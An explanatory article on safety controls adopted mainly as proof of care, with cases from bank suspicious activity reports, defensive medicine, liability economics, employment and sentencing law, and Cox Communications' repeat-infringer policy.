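# Safety controls adopted for their evidentiary value rather than their effectiveness

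## What does it mean to adopt a control for its evidentiary value?

A safety control is any measure that an organisation adopts to prevent or limit a harm, such as an inspection, a medical test, a filter on a computer system or a report to the authorities. An organisation that may face a lawsuit, a fine or a prosecution can have two reasons for adopting one: the control may prevent the harm, and it may later serve as proof that the organisation took care, whether or not it prevented anything. Often both reasons favour the same control, and nobody needs to tell them apart. The difference matters when a control does little for safety but makes good proof, or when a control works but leaves no evidence to show a court.

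In the United States, for example, banks must file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. William Fox, then FinCEN's director, told an audience of bankers and lawyers that a bank must file when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the transaction is a way around the reporting law, or that it has no apparent lawful purpose (*Remarks of William J. Fox*, 2004). Suppose that an analyst at a bank notices a customer's large cash withdrawals, learns that the customer is paying a builder, checks the story and believes it. The rules do not call for a report, but the analyst files one anyway.

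The analyst files because filing is safer for the bank than staying silent. If the analyst stays silent and the customer turns out to be a money launderer, the bank may face a penalty and will have to defend a decision that now looks careless, whereas it loses very little by reporting an innocent customer. The form's own instructions, *Bank Secrecy Act Suspicious Activity Report (BSA-SAR)* (2017), cite a federal law that gives banks "complete protection from civil liability" for such reports, including voluntary ones, and FinCEN's *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections For Financial Institutions Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* told banks that a court had upheld the protection. Fox called the result "defensive filing" and attributed it to banks' unwillingness to risk looking soft on money laundering or terrorist financing, an unwillingness Fox thought justified.

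Real bank staff face the invented analyst's dilemma. On a bankers' forum in June 2005, one member could not see what crime two customers might have committed, and a colleague agreed that the customers' explanations were satisfactory. Another member, Princess Romeo (2005), replied in *To SAR or not to SAR* that this would once have been reason enough not to file, but that examiners in the field were now "going after this stuff with gusto", whatever FinCEN wanted. NAFCU's *BSA Concerns*, a note from a trade association for credit unions, also mentions examiners who thought that credit unions were filing too many SARs, though an examiner's complaint is much less serious than a prosecution.

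### Two kinds of value

A control's evidentiary value is how useful it is to its operator as proof, after the event, that the operator took care. Its effectiveness is how much it reduces the harm it targets. A control can have a lot of either without the other.

| | Reduces the harm | Does little to reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong proof of care | A CT scan for a boy with a minor head injury | A privacy assessment that finds perfect compliance while courts rule against the company |
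| Weak proof of care | Translators and community ties that help to head off plots the public never hears of | Soldiers on guard at airports with no bullets in their guns |

The CT scan example comes from *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress. The agency described hypothetical patients to physicians and asked what they would do. One patient was a 15-year-old who had fallen off a skateboard. Almost half of the physicians would have ordered a CT scan of the head, and 45 percent of those would have done so mainly out of concern about a malpractice suit. Yet the agency did not call such tests useless. Occasionally one saves a life, though in many more cases it changes nothing. People who complain about box-ticking tend to forget this cell of the table, where a control is legally motivated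 and expensive but also slightly good for the patient.

When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. According to the German Marshall Fund's 2022 policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle showed that doing well in these assessments has little to do with protecting privacy. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Part of the explanation is that assessors compare a company with its own goals rather than an external standard.

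Both examples of weak proof come from counterterrorism. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) that the measures that work are largely invisible: investigation, translators, good relations with Islamic communities, and emergency services. The National Guard troops posted in US airports after the attacks of September 2001 were visible, but their guns were empty. Schneier's argument is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and placing the examples in the table also takes some judgement. An inquiry after an attack might give a government some credit for the soldiers, but probably less for a translator whose work had prevented a different attack.

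### Why proof of care is worth having

A record's value as evidence depends on what the law requires each side to prove. Suppose a forklift in a company's warehouse rolls into a visitor and breaks her leg. Under a rule of negligence, the company is liable only if it took less care than the law requires. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the visitor must ordinarily prove that the company owed her a duty, that it breached the duty, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury.

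The company's log of brake inspections is evidence about whether it breached its duty. The log is an audit trail, a set of dated records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what. A company whose mechanic glances at the brakes each morning and signs a sheet has a better defence than one that inspects its brakes thoroughly but writes nothing down, even though its forklifts may be less safe.

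Strict liability makes defendants liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. If that rule covered the forklift, the log would not be a defense to the visitor's claim, and the company could reduce what it owes only by having fewer accidents. Strict liability is seldom this absolute in practice. Its best-known form covers sellers of defective products, and the Congressional Research Service explains that the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can also add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Records are still useful in both situations, though less so than under negligence.

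The burden of proof, the duty to prove what one alleges, usually falls on the plaintiff in a civil case, but the defendant carries it for any affirmative defence, according to a glossary from Purdue Global Law School. Such a defence is a reason for the defendant to win, wholly or in part, even if the plaintiff has proved everything she needed to. *Affirmative Defenses to Negligence* contrasts this with rebuttal, in which the defendant only attacks the plaintiff's evidence. The distinction matters most when records are missing. If the visitor must prove carelessness, a gap in the log may hurt her as much as the company, but if the company must prove its care as a defence, it may lose the case because of the gap.

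Under many US laws, an organisation can reduce or escape liability by demonstrating an "effective" internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec found this pattern in environmental, employment, securities and health care law, among other fields. A safe harbour goes further. It protects an operator from liability if the operator meets stated conditions, which replace an open argument about whether the operator was careful enough. Banks that file suspicious activity reports (SARs) have this kind of protection, as do online services that take down material after a copyright complaint. Some AI rules give documents a comparable role. Stated conditions have the advantage of letting a firm know in advance whether it is protected. But if the conditions are easier to meet than the harm is to prevent, a firm can gain protection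 without doing much to improve safety.

### Neighbours that are easy to confuse with it

A control adopted for its evidentiary value differs from fraud in that the record it leaves can be true. The bank did file the report, and the physician did order the scan, whereas a mechanic who signs for an inspection that never took place creates a false record. The people involved need not be cynical. Krawiec thinks that most managers are sincerely committed to preventing violations. Even they pay for extra layers of compliance, because some employee of any large organisation will eventually break the law and the penalties are harsh for firms that lack the expected structures. The distinction from fraud is less clear for another group Krawiec describes, firms that profit from illegal conduct and copy the outward signs of a good programme. Every document in such a firm may be accurate even though the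 programme's purpose is dishonest.

Measures meant to reassure the public have a different audience from controls adopted as proof of care. What Schneier calls security theatre makes people feel safer, without making them safer, before anything has gone wrong. Proof of care is meant to persuade a judge, a regulator or a committee of inquiry afterwards. In *CYA Security* (2007), Schneier described officials who had that later audience in mind. An advertising campaign had placed blinking signs showing cartoon characters around Boston. Police took them for bombs, closed parts of the city and spent more than a million dollars. Schneier argued that nobody would have blamed the police for missing a rucksack full of explosives in a crowded cinema, but everybody would have blamed them for ignoring a strange device with wires and lights. Like the bank analyst, they concentrated on the threats they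 would be blamed for missing.

Some controls fail even though the people who chose them expected them to work. An operator who made this mistake while seeking safety has reason to repair or drop the control on learning that it does nothing, whereas one who wanted proof has reason to keep it for as long as courts and regulators accept it. The two can look identical from the outside. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most physicians who would test aggressively, in cases where expert panels thought a conservative approach acceptable, believed that the tests were medically necessary.

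Writers in several fields have named parts of this territory:

- Defensive practice, in medicine, means ordering tests or avoiding risky patients primarily to reduce one's exposure to malpractice liability.
- Cosmetic compliance is Krawiec's term for internal programmes that lower a firm's liability without lowering its misconduct.
- Symbolic compliance means adopting policies, offices or documents that satisfy a rule without changing practice; Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, describes courts that infer fair treatment of employees from the mere presence of anti-discrimination policies.
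- Proxy compliance, as Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, define it in a mathematical model of AI vendors, means meeting the observable requirement exactly while reducing harm less than would be best for society.
- Audit-washing is the German Marshall Fund's word for inadequate audits that give false assurance of compliance; Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn in similar terms that internal audits of AI systems easily become "safety-washing".

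These labels rest on different criteria. Whether medicine is defensive depends on the motive, so it can be defensive even when it helps the patient. Whether compliance is cosmetic depends on its results. Proxy compliance is judged against an ideal, so a vendor can be guilty of it while preventing a fair amount of harm. Evidence that one of these practices is common therefore does not show that the others are.

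### How to recognise it

Knowing the motive would settle most cases, but researchers can rarely observe it. The Office of Technology Assessment explained why asking physicians about their motives is unreliable. They may exaggerate their fear of lawsuits to help the campaign for malpractice reform. A questionnaire that lists lawsuits among the possible reasons may prompt them to give that reason. Without such a list, they may give only clinical reasons, as they would in an examination. Some habits are so old that physicians no longer know what started them.

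The agency tried to avoid this problem by concealing the purpose of its surveys and listing malpractice as one of five possible reasons. For the typical test or procedure, about 8 percent of the physicians who chose it did so mainly because they feared a lawsuit. That figure is probably too high for ordinary practice, because experts chose cases likely to provoke that fear, but it also leaves out defensive habits that have become unconscious. Companies are even harder to question, because a memo admitting that a control exists to please a jury would be strong evidence against them in court.

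So the evidence has to come from behaviour. Three tests apply throughout:

1. Exposure: operators use the control more where their legal exposure is greater.
2. Harm: the harm does not fall as use of the control rises.
3. Neglect: the same operators neglect effective measures that leave no record.

Passing the exposure test alone proves little, because deterrence is one of the purposes of tort law. If hospitals that face more lawsuits order more tests and their patients live longer, liability is working as intended. The harm test alone does not distinguish the search for proof from an honest mistake or security theatre. Passing both tests suggests waste but not necessarily danger, because Krawiec's sincere managers may be adding useless paperwork on top of real precautions. Only neglect shows that proof has displaced safety, and neglect can have other causes, such as cost, ignorance and politics.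 Schneier's politicians, for example, neglect invisible measures for electoral rather than legal reasons.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Neglect is the hardest to document, since a measure that leaves no record gives researchers little to count. Exposure seems easier, because researchers can compare physicians in places with high and low malpractice premiums if they have data on how sick the patients were. But this comparison detects only differences between physicians. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that physicians everywhere read about the same enormous verdicts, and that a small risk of a lawsuit may make them almost as defensive as a large one. If physicians are equally afraid of lawsuits everywhere, their use of a control will not vary with exposure, however defensive that use is.

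## Why can liability reward the record more than the result?

In the simplest economic model of accidents, fear of a lawsuit makes people exactly as careful as they ought to be. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, Shavell (2005) credits this result to a 1973 article by J. P. Brown.

In the model, an operator spends x on care, and an accident does harm h. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and x* is the amount of care that minimizes this total. Under strict liability, the operator pays for its care and for every accident. Its cost then equals society's, so it chooses x*. Under negligence, suppose courts require exactly x*. An operator that spends x* owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Spending more would waste money, and spending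 less would make it liable for every accident, which would cost more than it saved on care. So it chooses x* again.

Courts need to know much more under negligence than under strict liability, because besides observing the harm they must work out how much care would have been best and observe how much the operator took. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, assumed "for ease of exposition" that courts can easily tell whether someone took due care. The later survey drops that assumption. If courts cannot observe some part of a person's care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, they cannot make it part of the legal standard, and a driver who wants only to avoid liability has no reason to check it often enough. Under strict liability the driver still has a reason, because he or she pays for the crash whether or not the court can observe that care.

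### A court that sees only the record

A hypothetical operator has a 10 percent risk of an accident each year. An accident causes $1,000 of harm, and a court that finds the operator negligent awards the full amount. Two controls are for sale. Control A costs $12 and halves the risk but leaves no record. Control B costs $10 and doesn't reduce the risk but produces an excellent record. Courts find negligence after 80 percent of accidents without that record and 20 percent with it.

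| Controls bought | Cost of controls | Accident risk | Chance of a negligence finding after an accident | Operator's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | 80% | $80 | $100 |
| A only | $12 | 5% | 80% | $52 | $62 |
| B only | $10 | 10% | 20% | $30 | $110 |
| Both | $22 | 5% | 20% | $32 | $72 |

The operator's expected cost is the price of its controls plus the damages it expects to pay. With A only, that is $12 + (5% × 80% × $1,000) = $52. Society's cost leaves out the chance of a negligence finding, because somebody bears the harm whether or not a court makes the operator pay for it.

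The operator buys only B, the worst of the four outcomes for society, worse even than buying nothing. It could easily afford A as well, but A's halving of the risk would save it $40 in expected damages without B and only $10 with B, which is less than the $12 that A costs. A good file reduces what the operator pays for an accident, so the operator gains less by preventing one.

Under strict liability, the operator bears the costs in society's column, so it buys A. It would also buy A under negligence if courts were fully informed. A costs $12 and prevents $50 of expected harm, so such courts would require it. An operator with A would then never owe damages, and the file would be worthless.

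The result depends heavily on how persuasive the file is. If B cut findings of negligence only to 25 percent, the operator would buy both controls. If A left as good a record as B does, the operator would buy only A. The table also treats B as pure waste, which would be too harsh a view of record-keeping in general. Parchomovsky and Stein (2010) argue in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior* that people will generate evidence for court regardless of the social cost. But they add that such evidence makes trials cheaper and more accurate, and that this benefit sometimes exceeds the cost. The benefit cannot exceed the cost in the table, where B helps a careless operator look careful, but it could if the record tracked real care.

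### Uncertain standards

Operators seldom know in advance how much care a court will require. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) analysed how this uncertainty affects operators' behaviour, and they developed the analysis further in a 1986 article. If x is the level of care, the operator minimises x + P(x)H(x), where H(x) is the expected harm and P(x) is the probability that a court will hold the operator liable for it. Both H(x) and P(x) fall as care rises.

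The operator, unsure whether it will be held liable, has a reason to take less care, because it may escape liability anyway and so gains only part of the benefit of reducing harm. It also has a reason to take more, because extra care improves its chance of paying nothing at all.

Which of these effects is larger depends on the numbers at x*, where, by definition, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Suppose the expected harm is $50 and the chance of liability is 80 percent. The extra dollar then saves the operator 80 cents in damages by reducing harm, 20 cents less than it costs. If the dollar also lowers the chance of liability by one percentage point, it saves another 50 cents, and the operator will take more care than is best for society. If it lowers the chance by only a fifth of a point, it saves another 10 cents, and the operator will take too little.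 In general, the operator takes too much care when −P′(x*)H(x*) is greater than 1 − P(x*), and too little when it is smaller.

Operators tend to take too much care when courts' errors cluster closely around the true standard, because a little more care then greatly reduces their exposure to lawsuits. They tend to take too little when the outcome is nearly random, or when good care leaves almost no expected harm. Even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction, the effects on care do not cancel out. Risk aversion pushes operators towards more care.

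Operators tend to take too much care because one that narrowly fails the standard pays for the entire accident. If it paid only for the harm that due care would have prevented, a narrow failure would cost it almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell show that it would never take too much care. The traditional advice to multiply damages by one over the probability of liability is correct only under that damages rule. When a narrow failure costs the full amount, the right multiplier is smaller, and it is below one wherever operators already take too much care.

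Not everyone finds this framework useful. *Probabilistic Compliance* describes its central ambiguity as still largely undeveloped and argues that less uncertainty tends to make people's positions more compliant. The framework also treats the standard of care as fixed, whereas courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same trade do. Once most physicians order an unneeded test, a physician who omits it looks careless, and cautious physicians have to do more than order it.

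For records, though, the important assumption is that the same spending both reduces harm and impresses courts. Controls A and B separate the two effects. If a is spending on safety and b is spending on proof, the operator minimises a + b + P(b)H(a), where P is the chance of liability and H is the harm. It stops buying safety when the next dollar would prevent less than 1/P dollars of harm. With an 80 percent chance of liability, that threshold is $1.25 of harm per dollar. With a 20 percent chance, it is $5, so the operator rejects control A, which prevents about $4.17. In this version, the operator can buy too much proof and too little safety, but never too much safety.

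### Paying for the task that can be measured

Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents thought a fixed salary would be better, because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication for the basic skills tested.

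Holmstrom and Milgrom's model makes the opponents' argument precise. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total, so more effort on one task makes effort on the others more burdensome. For example, an owner who hires a contractor to remodel a house can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing if the contractor provides none of these. If the owner pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all the effort into being punctual. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

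The theory also fits research the paper cites by Anderson and Schmittlein, who found that electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, when the firms find individual sales hard to measure.

When courts give an operator credit for well-documented care, they reward the measurable task, much as a bonus would. Takáts's model of bank reporting and Burnat and Davidson's model of AI vendors also depend on what an enforcer can observe. But courts cannot easily copy the homeowner's solution of a fixed fee, because the equivalent would be to give documents no weight, and that would leave a judge in a negligence case with very little evidence.

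The argument for the fixed fee has two weak points. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a reward because they enjoy it up to a limit. If an operator cares only about liability, withdrawing the credit for documents would end the paperwork without producing any safety. They also assume that the tasks compete, but when doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable one increases effort on both, and the best bonus is larger. The effect of rewarding documents therefore depends largely on what the form requires. A mechanic who must write down the thickness of each brake pad has to measure it or lie, while one who only has to sign has less reason to look at the brakes.

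Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company might follow this advice by having a compliance office keep the records while engineers work on safety. The engineers would then lose no time to paperwork, but record-keeping could still take money from their budget, since the company has to decide how much to spend on each department.

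### Precautions that have to be repeated

Some precautions are much harder to prove than others. In 1988 the legal scholar Mark Grady distinguished durable precautions, which an operator buys once, from nondurable ones, which somebody has to remember to repeat. Better brakes on a forklift are a durable precaution, while checking them every morning is a nondurable one. *The American Negligence Rule* (2019) also has a category for precaution plans, and discusses which omissions juries will forgive.

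After an accident, an investigator can inspect the better brakes but not the morning check. Nobody performs a daily task perfectly, either. A mechanic who remembers the check 99 percent of the time will miss two or three of 250 working days, and has only about an 8 percent chance of getting through the year without a miss. If the accident happens on one of the missed days, the court sees the miss but not the 247 or so mornings when the mechanic did the check. Shavell likewise argues that drivers control their general habit of attention but not every momentary slip, and that courts usually observe only the slip. Cooter and Porat, in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, object that reasonable people lapse from time to time, and that holding them liable for it distorts their incentives to take care.

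The signed sheet is the easiest solution to this problem, and it gives the operator more reason to ensure that the sheet is signed than that the check is done. Operators are probably most drawn to something like control B where safety depends on many small acts of attention, as in nursing on a ward or reviewing bank transactions all day. They are probably less drawn to it where safety comes from equipment that an investigator can examine.

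### Judging care after the accident

Courts also judge care after they know that it failed. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how this bias affects judgments of negligence. Their participants were 76 Stanford undergraduates, who listened to about half an hour of recorded testimony with slides.

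The story concerned a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and make the river flood, which an operator on duty could prevent by raising it. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the precaution was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Twenty-five students acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors. They heard nearly identical evidence, but in their version the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. They were told to judge the risk by what the city had known when it made the decision.

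Of the committee members, 24 percent would have hired the operator, but 57 percent of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so. About half of the jurors had heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events might have turned out. The warning made little difference, as 56 percent of those who heard it found the city liable, against 58 percent of those who did not.

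The gap is large for such a simple change, though the setting was artificial. The students decided alone, without the deliberation of a real jury, and nobody told the jurors that the plaintiff had the burden of proof, which Kamin and Rachlinski admit may have widened the gap. The experiment also doesn't prove that the jurors, rather than the committee, were wrong. People may underestimate the risk of disasters that have not happened yet, in which case the committee was too relaxed. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* also distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the assumption that anyone who causes an accident must have been careless. Either bias could lead to a guilty verdict after a flood.

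Kamin and Rachlinski expect operators to respond by spending more on precautions than the risks justify. Their experiment can't show whether operators would also spend more on records, because every group saw the same documents. One of these, a city memorandum recommending that Duluth consider a winter operator, was unlikely to help the defence. If good records can overcome hindsight bias, the bias makes them more valuable. But if jurors blame the operator whatever the records show, negligence becomes close to strict liability and the records lose their value. In the table, if courts found negligence after 80 percent of accidents with or without B, the operator would buy A alone, so a bias that is unfair to careful operators could still make careless ones safer.

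### Customers, conscience and insurance

The table is based on the assumptions that the operator cares only about its own costs and that its victims can punish it only in court. Relaxing either assumption changes the answer.

Suppose first that the victims are the operator's regular customers and know how risky it is. They will pay less for its product by the amount of harm they expect to bear. Courts leave $80 of expected harm uncompensated if the operator buys only B, and $10 if it buys only A. Adding these losses to the operator's costs gives $110 for B and $62 for A, the same as society's costs, so the operator buys A. Shavell shows that, in general, firms take the right amount of care without any liability if customers can observe the risk of each product. But if customers know only the average risk in the industry, a safer firm cannot charge more and has no commercial reason to be safer.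 Repeat business also does not protect strangers, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant or the victims of a bank customer's crimes.

Even a slight concern for others can change the operator's decision. With B in place, A costs the operator $12 and saves it $10, a net loss of $2. But A also prevents $50 of expected harm to others, so an operator that values such harm at more than 4 cents on the dollar will buy it. It will still buy B as well, because B saves it money regardless of its concern for others. The likely result is a safe operator with a good deal of useless paperwork, much like Krawiec's sincere managers, and a cost to society of $72 instead of the ideal $62.

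Insurance helps less than one might expect. An insurer that can observe an operator's care will charge careful operators less, and Shavell shows that under strict liability this leads them to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, however, the insurer pays only when a court holds the operator liable. It expects to pay $40 with A alone and $20 with B alone, so even an insurer with full information will offer a larger discount for B, the file, and the operator will still choose it. If the insurer sees neither control and covers every judgment for a flat premium, the operator has no financial reason to buy either. In practice, an insurer may well have to judge an operator by its records too, which gives the operator a second reason to keep good ones.

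## Do courts and prosecutors accept a written programme as proof of care?

In the example of controls A and B, a good file cut the chance of a negligence finding from 80 percent to 20 percent. Nobody has measured the effect in real courts, and it probably depends heavily on who reads the file and how closely. American employment law is a good place to start, because judges there have weighed employers' written policies for decades.

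### Harassment policies

In June 1998 the US Supreme Court held in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* that an employer is liable when a supervisor sexually harasses an employee. The employer has no defence if the harassment led to a dismissal, a demotion or a similar official act. Otherwise it can escape liability, or reduce the damages, by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or otherwise avoid the harm.

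A written policy is not enough if employees never receive it. Boca Raton, Florida, had a policy against harassment but never distributed it to its beach staff, and the city lost when Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard, sued. A policy that employees have received helps with both halves of the defence, because it is evidence of care and makes an employee who never complained look unreasonable. She may have kept quiet because she feared retaliation or had seen earlier complaints achieve nothing, but a judge who reads only the written procedure will not learn that.

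In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) coded how judges treated employers' structures, such as grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies, in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Some judges only mentioned a structure, while others treated it as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred. The strongest response was deference, in which the judge inferred fair treatment from the structure's existence without examining its quality. Deference became more common over the period, and it was most likely when plaintiffs had little clout and when judges had to rule on things about an organisation that they could not observe.

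Legal endogeneity, the study's term for the underlying process, means that the people whom a law regulates help to determine what it requires. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with their own procedures, which spread until every responsible employer seemed to have them. Employers' lawyers then cited the procedures in court, and judges came to accept them as a sign of compliance. Employers who invest in proof therefore also shift the legal standard towards the kind of proof they already have.

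Deference appears to help employers win. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that, in the same set of opinions, employers did much better when judges relied uncritically on the presence of such structures. But the deference may not have caused the wins. An employer with a working grievance procedure may really discriminate less, and a judge already persuaded by other evidence may simply add a sentence about the policy. Published opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle, and the sample ends a year after *Faragher*. The two articles establish that judges often accepted structures at face value, but not how many cases employers won because of them.

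### Credit for a compliance programme

Convicted companies can also seek a lower fine by pointing to their compliance programmes. Since 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines for organisations have based fines on a culpability score, which starts at five points and drops by three if the company had an "effective" compliance programme. For a company with a base fine of $10 million, reducing the score from five to two lowers the fine range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The guidelines also state that a programme's failure to prevent the crime in question does not necessarily make it ineffective, since otherwise no convicted company could qualify.

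*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), a review by the US Sentencing Commission, reports that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 had received the reduction for an effective compliance programme. Nearly nine in ten of those sentenced had no compliance programme, and most had fewer than fifty employees.

Only 11 companies received the credit, which at first sight is a problem for Krawiec's argument that the law rewards cosmetic compliance. If judges were so easy to impress, far more companies should have received it. Krawiec's explanation resembles Edelman's. Legislators leave the meaning of an "effective" programme open, and compliance lawyers, consultants and managers settle it in ways that suit themselves, a process Krawiec calls negotiated governance. Courts cannot easily tell a good programme from an imitation. Krawiec expected this to produce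 too little deterrence and a growing number of expensive programmes that may not work.

The count covers only companies that were charged and convicted, and a company whose programme impresses the prosecutor may never reach a sentencing judge. Under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company should consider its compliance programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of the decision, so a company can earn some leniency with a programme built after it was caught.

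The Justice Department declined to charge the investment bank Morgan Stanley in 2012, when Garth Peterson, a managing director in its Chinese property business, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's internal controls. The department publicly explained that Morgan Stanley had trained Peterson on the anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him to obey it at least 35 times. The bank had also reported the matter itself and cooperated, so the programme was only part of the reason. The training and reminders are weak evidence that the programme was effective, since Peterson broke the rules anyway. They are better evidence that he acted against the bank's wishes, which is a fair reason not to prosecute the bank.

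The Justice Department now instructs prosecutors to look beyond the written programme. Under the September 2024 version of its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, they consider whether a programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. The third question is the right one for safety, but much of the material for answering it comes from the company and its lawyers. The department does not publish figures showing how much a programme helps a company, such as how often prosecutors drop a case because of one. Programmes probably benefit companies mainly before charges are filed, but the evidence for this is limited to stated policy and a few prominent cases.

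Directors face a related question when shareholders sue them for poor supervision. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to the board's attention, and that they are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. Shareholders of the bank AmSouth sued its directors after it paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to file suspicious activity reports. The directors won in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), helped by a consultant's report describing the compliance staff, policies and training that the board had put in place. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, because the board had no committee or regular procedure for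 food safety and its minutes recorded no regular discussion of it. A board with a reporting system is therefore fairly safe from liability even if the system fails badly, unless the directors knowingly ignore its warnings.

### Cox's thirteen strikes

Courts can rarely compare a written programme with a candid account of how employees used it, but they could in the litigation over Cox Communications. The American internet provider had about 4.5 million subscribers, some of whom used the BitTorrent file-sharing system to copy music illegally.

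The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives online services a safe harbour from liability for their users' infringement. Services that host users' files must take material down after a complaint, but an access provider like Cox only carries data and has nothing to take down. The condition that mattered for Cox was one that applies to every service. It had to have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. The Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), an appeal court's ruling in a suit by a music publisher, describes the policy that Cox adopted:

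| Complaints about a subscriber | Cox's response |
|---|---|
| First | None |
| Second to seventh | A warning by email |
| Eighth and ninth | Access only to a warning page, until the subscriber clicks to acknowledge it |
| Tenth and eleventh | Suspension, until the subscriber calls a technician |
| Twelfth | Suspension, until the subscriber speaks to a specialised technician |
| Thirteenth | Suspension, and consideration of termination |

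Cox's policy was lenient even as written. Cox counted at most one complaint per subscriber per day, limited how many it would process from any one copyright owner in a day, reset the count after six months, and never terminated a subscriber automatically.

In practice, until the autumn of 2012, Cox terminated subscribers and then reconnected them. The trial court's opinion, the Eastern District of Virginia's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC et al v. Cox Enterprises, Inc. et al* (2015), quotes Cox's internal emails at length. Jason Zabek, who managed the network abuse team, told his staff in 2009 that Cox still had to terminate subscribers to comply with the safe harbour, but that "once termination is complete, we have fulfilled our obligation". Staff could then reconnect the customer and restart the count from zero. Zabek called this an "unwritten semi-policy" and told staff not to talk about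 it. In 2010 he explained that restarting the count would let Cox collect a few more weeks of payments. Asked in 2011 what to tell a customer on his third termination, he replied "DMCA = reactivate".

The records became less truthful over time. In August 2011 Zabek reminded colleagues that they had to terminate customers' service to keep the protection. Joseph Sikes, a senior engineer on the team, agreed, but thought that technicians were no longer removing the service and were just clicking a button that added a termination to the customer's history. Sikes later described a "soft" termination as a suspension under another name and asked a colleague to keep the term among themselves.

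After Cox began terminating customers "for real" in the autumn of 2012, terminations fell from an average of 15.5 a month to 0.8. Between September 2012 and November 2014, when the publisher BMG sued, Cox terminated 22 accounts and issued about 711,000 warnings and suspensions. Seventeen of the 22 customers had also failed to pay their bills on time or used too much bandwidth. When one customer reached the end of the process in 2014, Sikes pointed out that the account was worth over $400 a month and ordered another suspension, "one LAST time". He also wanted the notes on final suspensions to show that staff had covered "EVERYTHING" with the customer. In the three months after BMG sued, terminations rose to 11.6 a month.

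That rise fits the exposure test, since Cox used the control more once a lawsuit had made it valuable. The case fits the neglect test less well, but Cox could clearly enforce rules when it wanted to. It allowed customers only three strikes for excessive bandwidth use, and the reconnection policy excluded spammers and hackers. As Zabek observed, those customers hurt the network, whereas copyright infringers did not. Cox was more lenient with infringers, who harmed music publishers instead.

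It is less certain whether the programme reduced infringement. Cox maintained that the vast majority of cases ended before termination became necessary. Some warnings probably worked, particularly on parents who did not know what their children were downloading. But Cox also justified ignoring first complaints on the ground that many accounts never received a second. Any of those customers who stopped infringing did so without hearing from Cox, so the programme can hardly be credited with stopping them.

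### How Cox lost the safe harbour

The trial judge decided the safe-harbour question against Cox without sending it to a jury, and the Fourth Circuit agreed. Cox argued that a "repeat infringer" meant someone a court had repeatedly found liable. The judges gave the term its ordinary meaning, and added that Cox's own policy had counted complaints, not court rulings. They refused to protect a provider that terminated customers "as a symbolic gesture" before reconnecting them indiscriminately. Because the safe harbour is a defence, Cox also had to produce evidence that it had followed its policy, and it could not point to a customer it had terminated for infringing again after a final warning.

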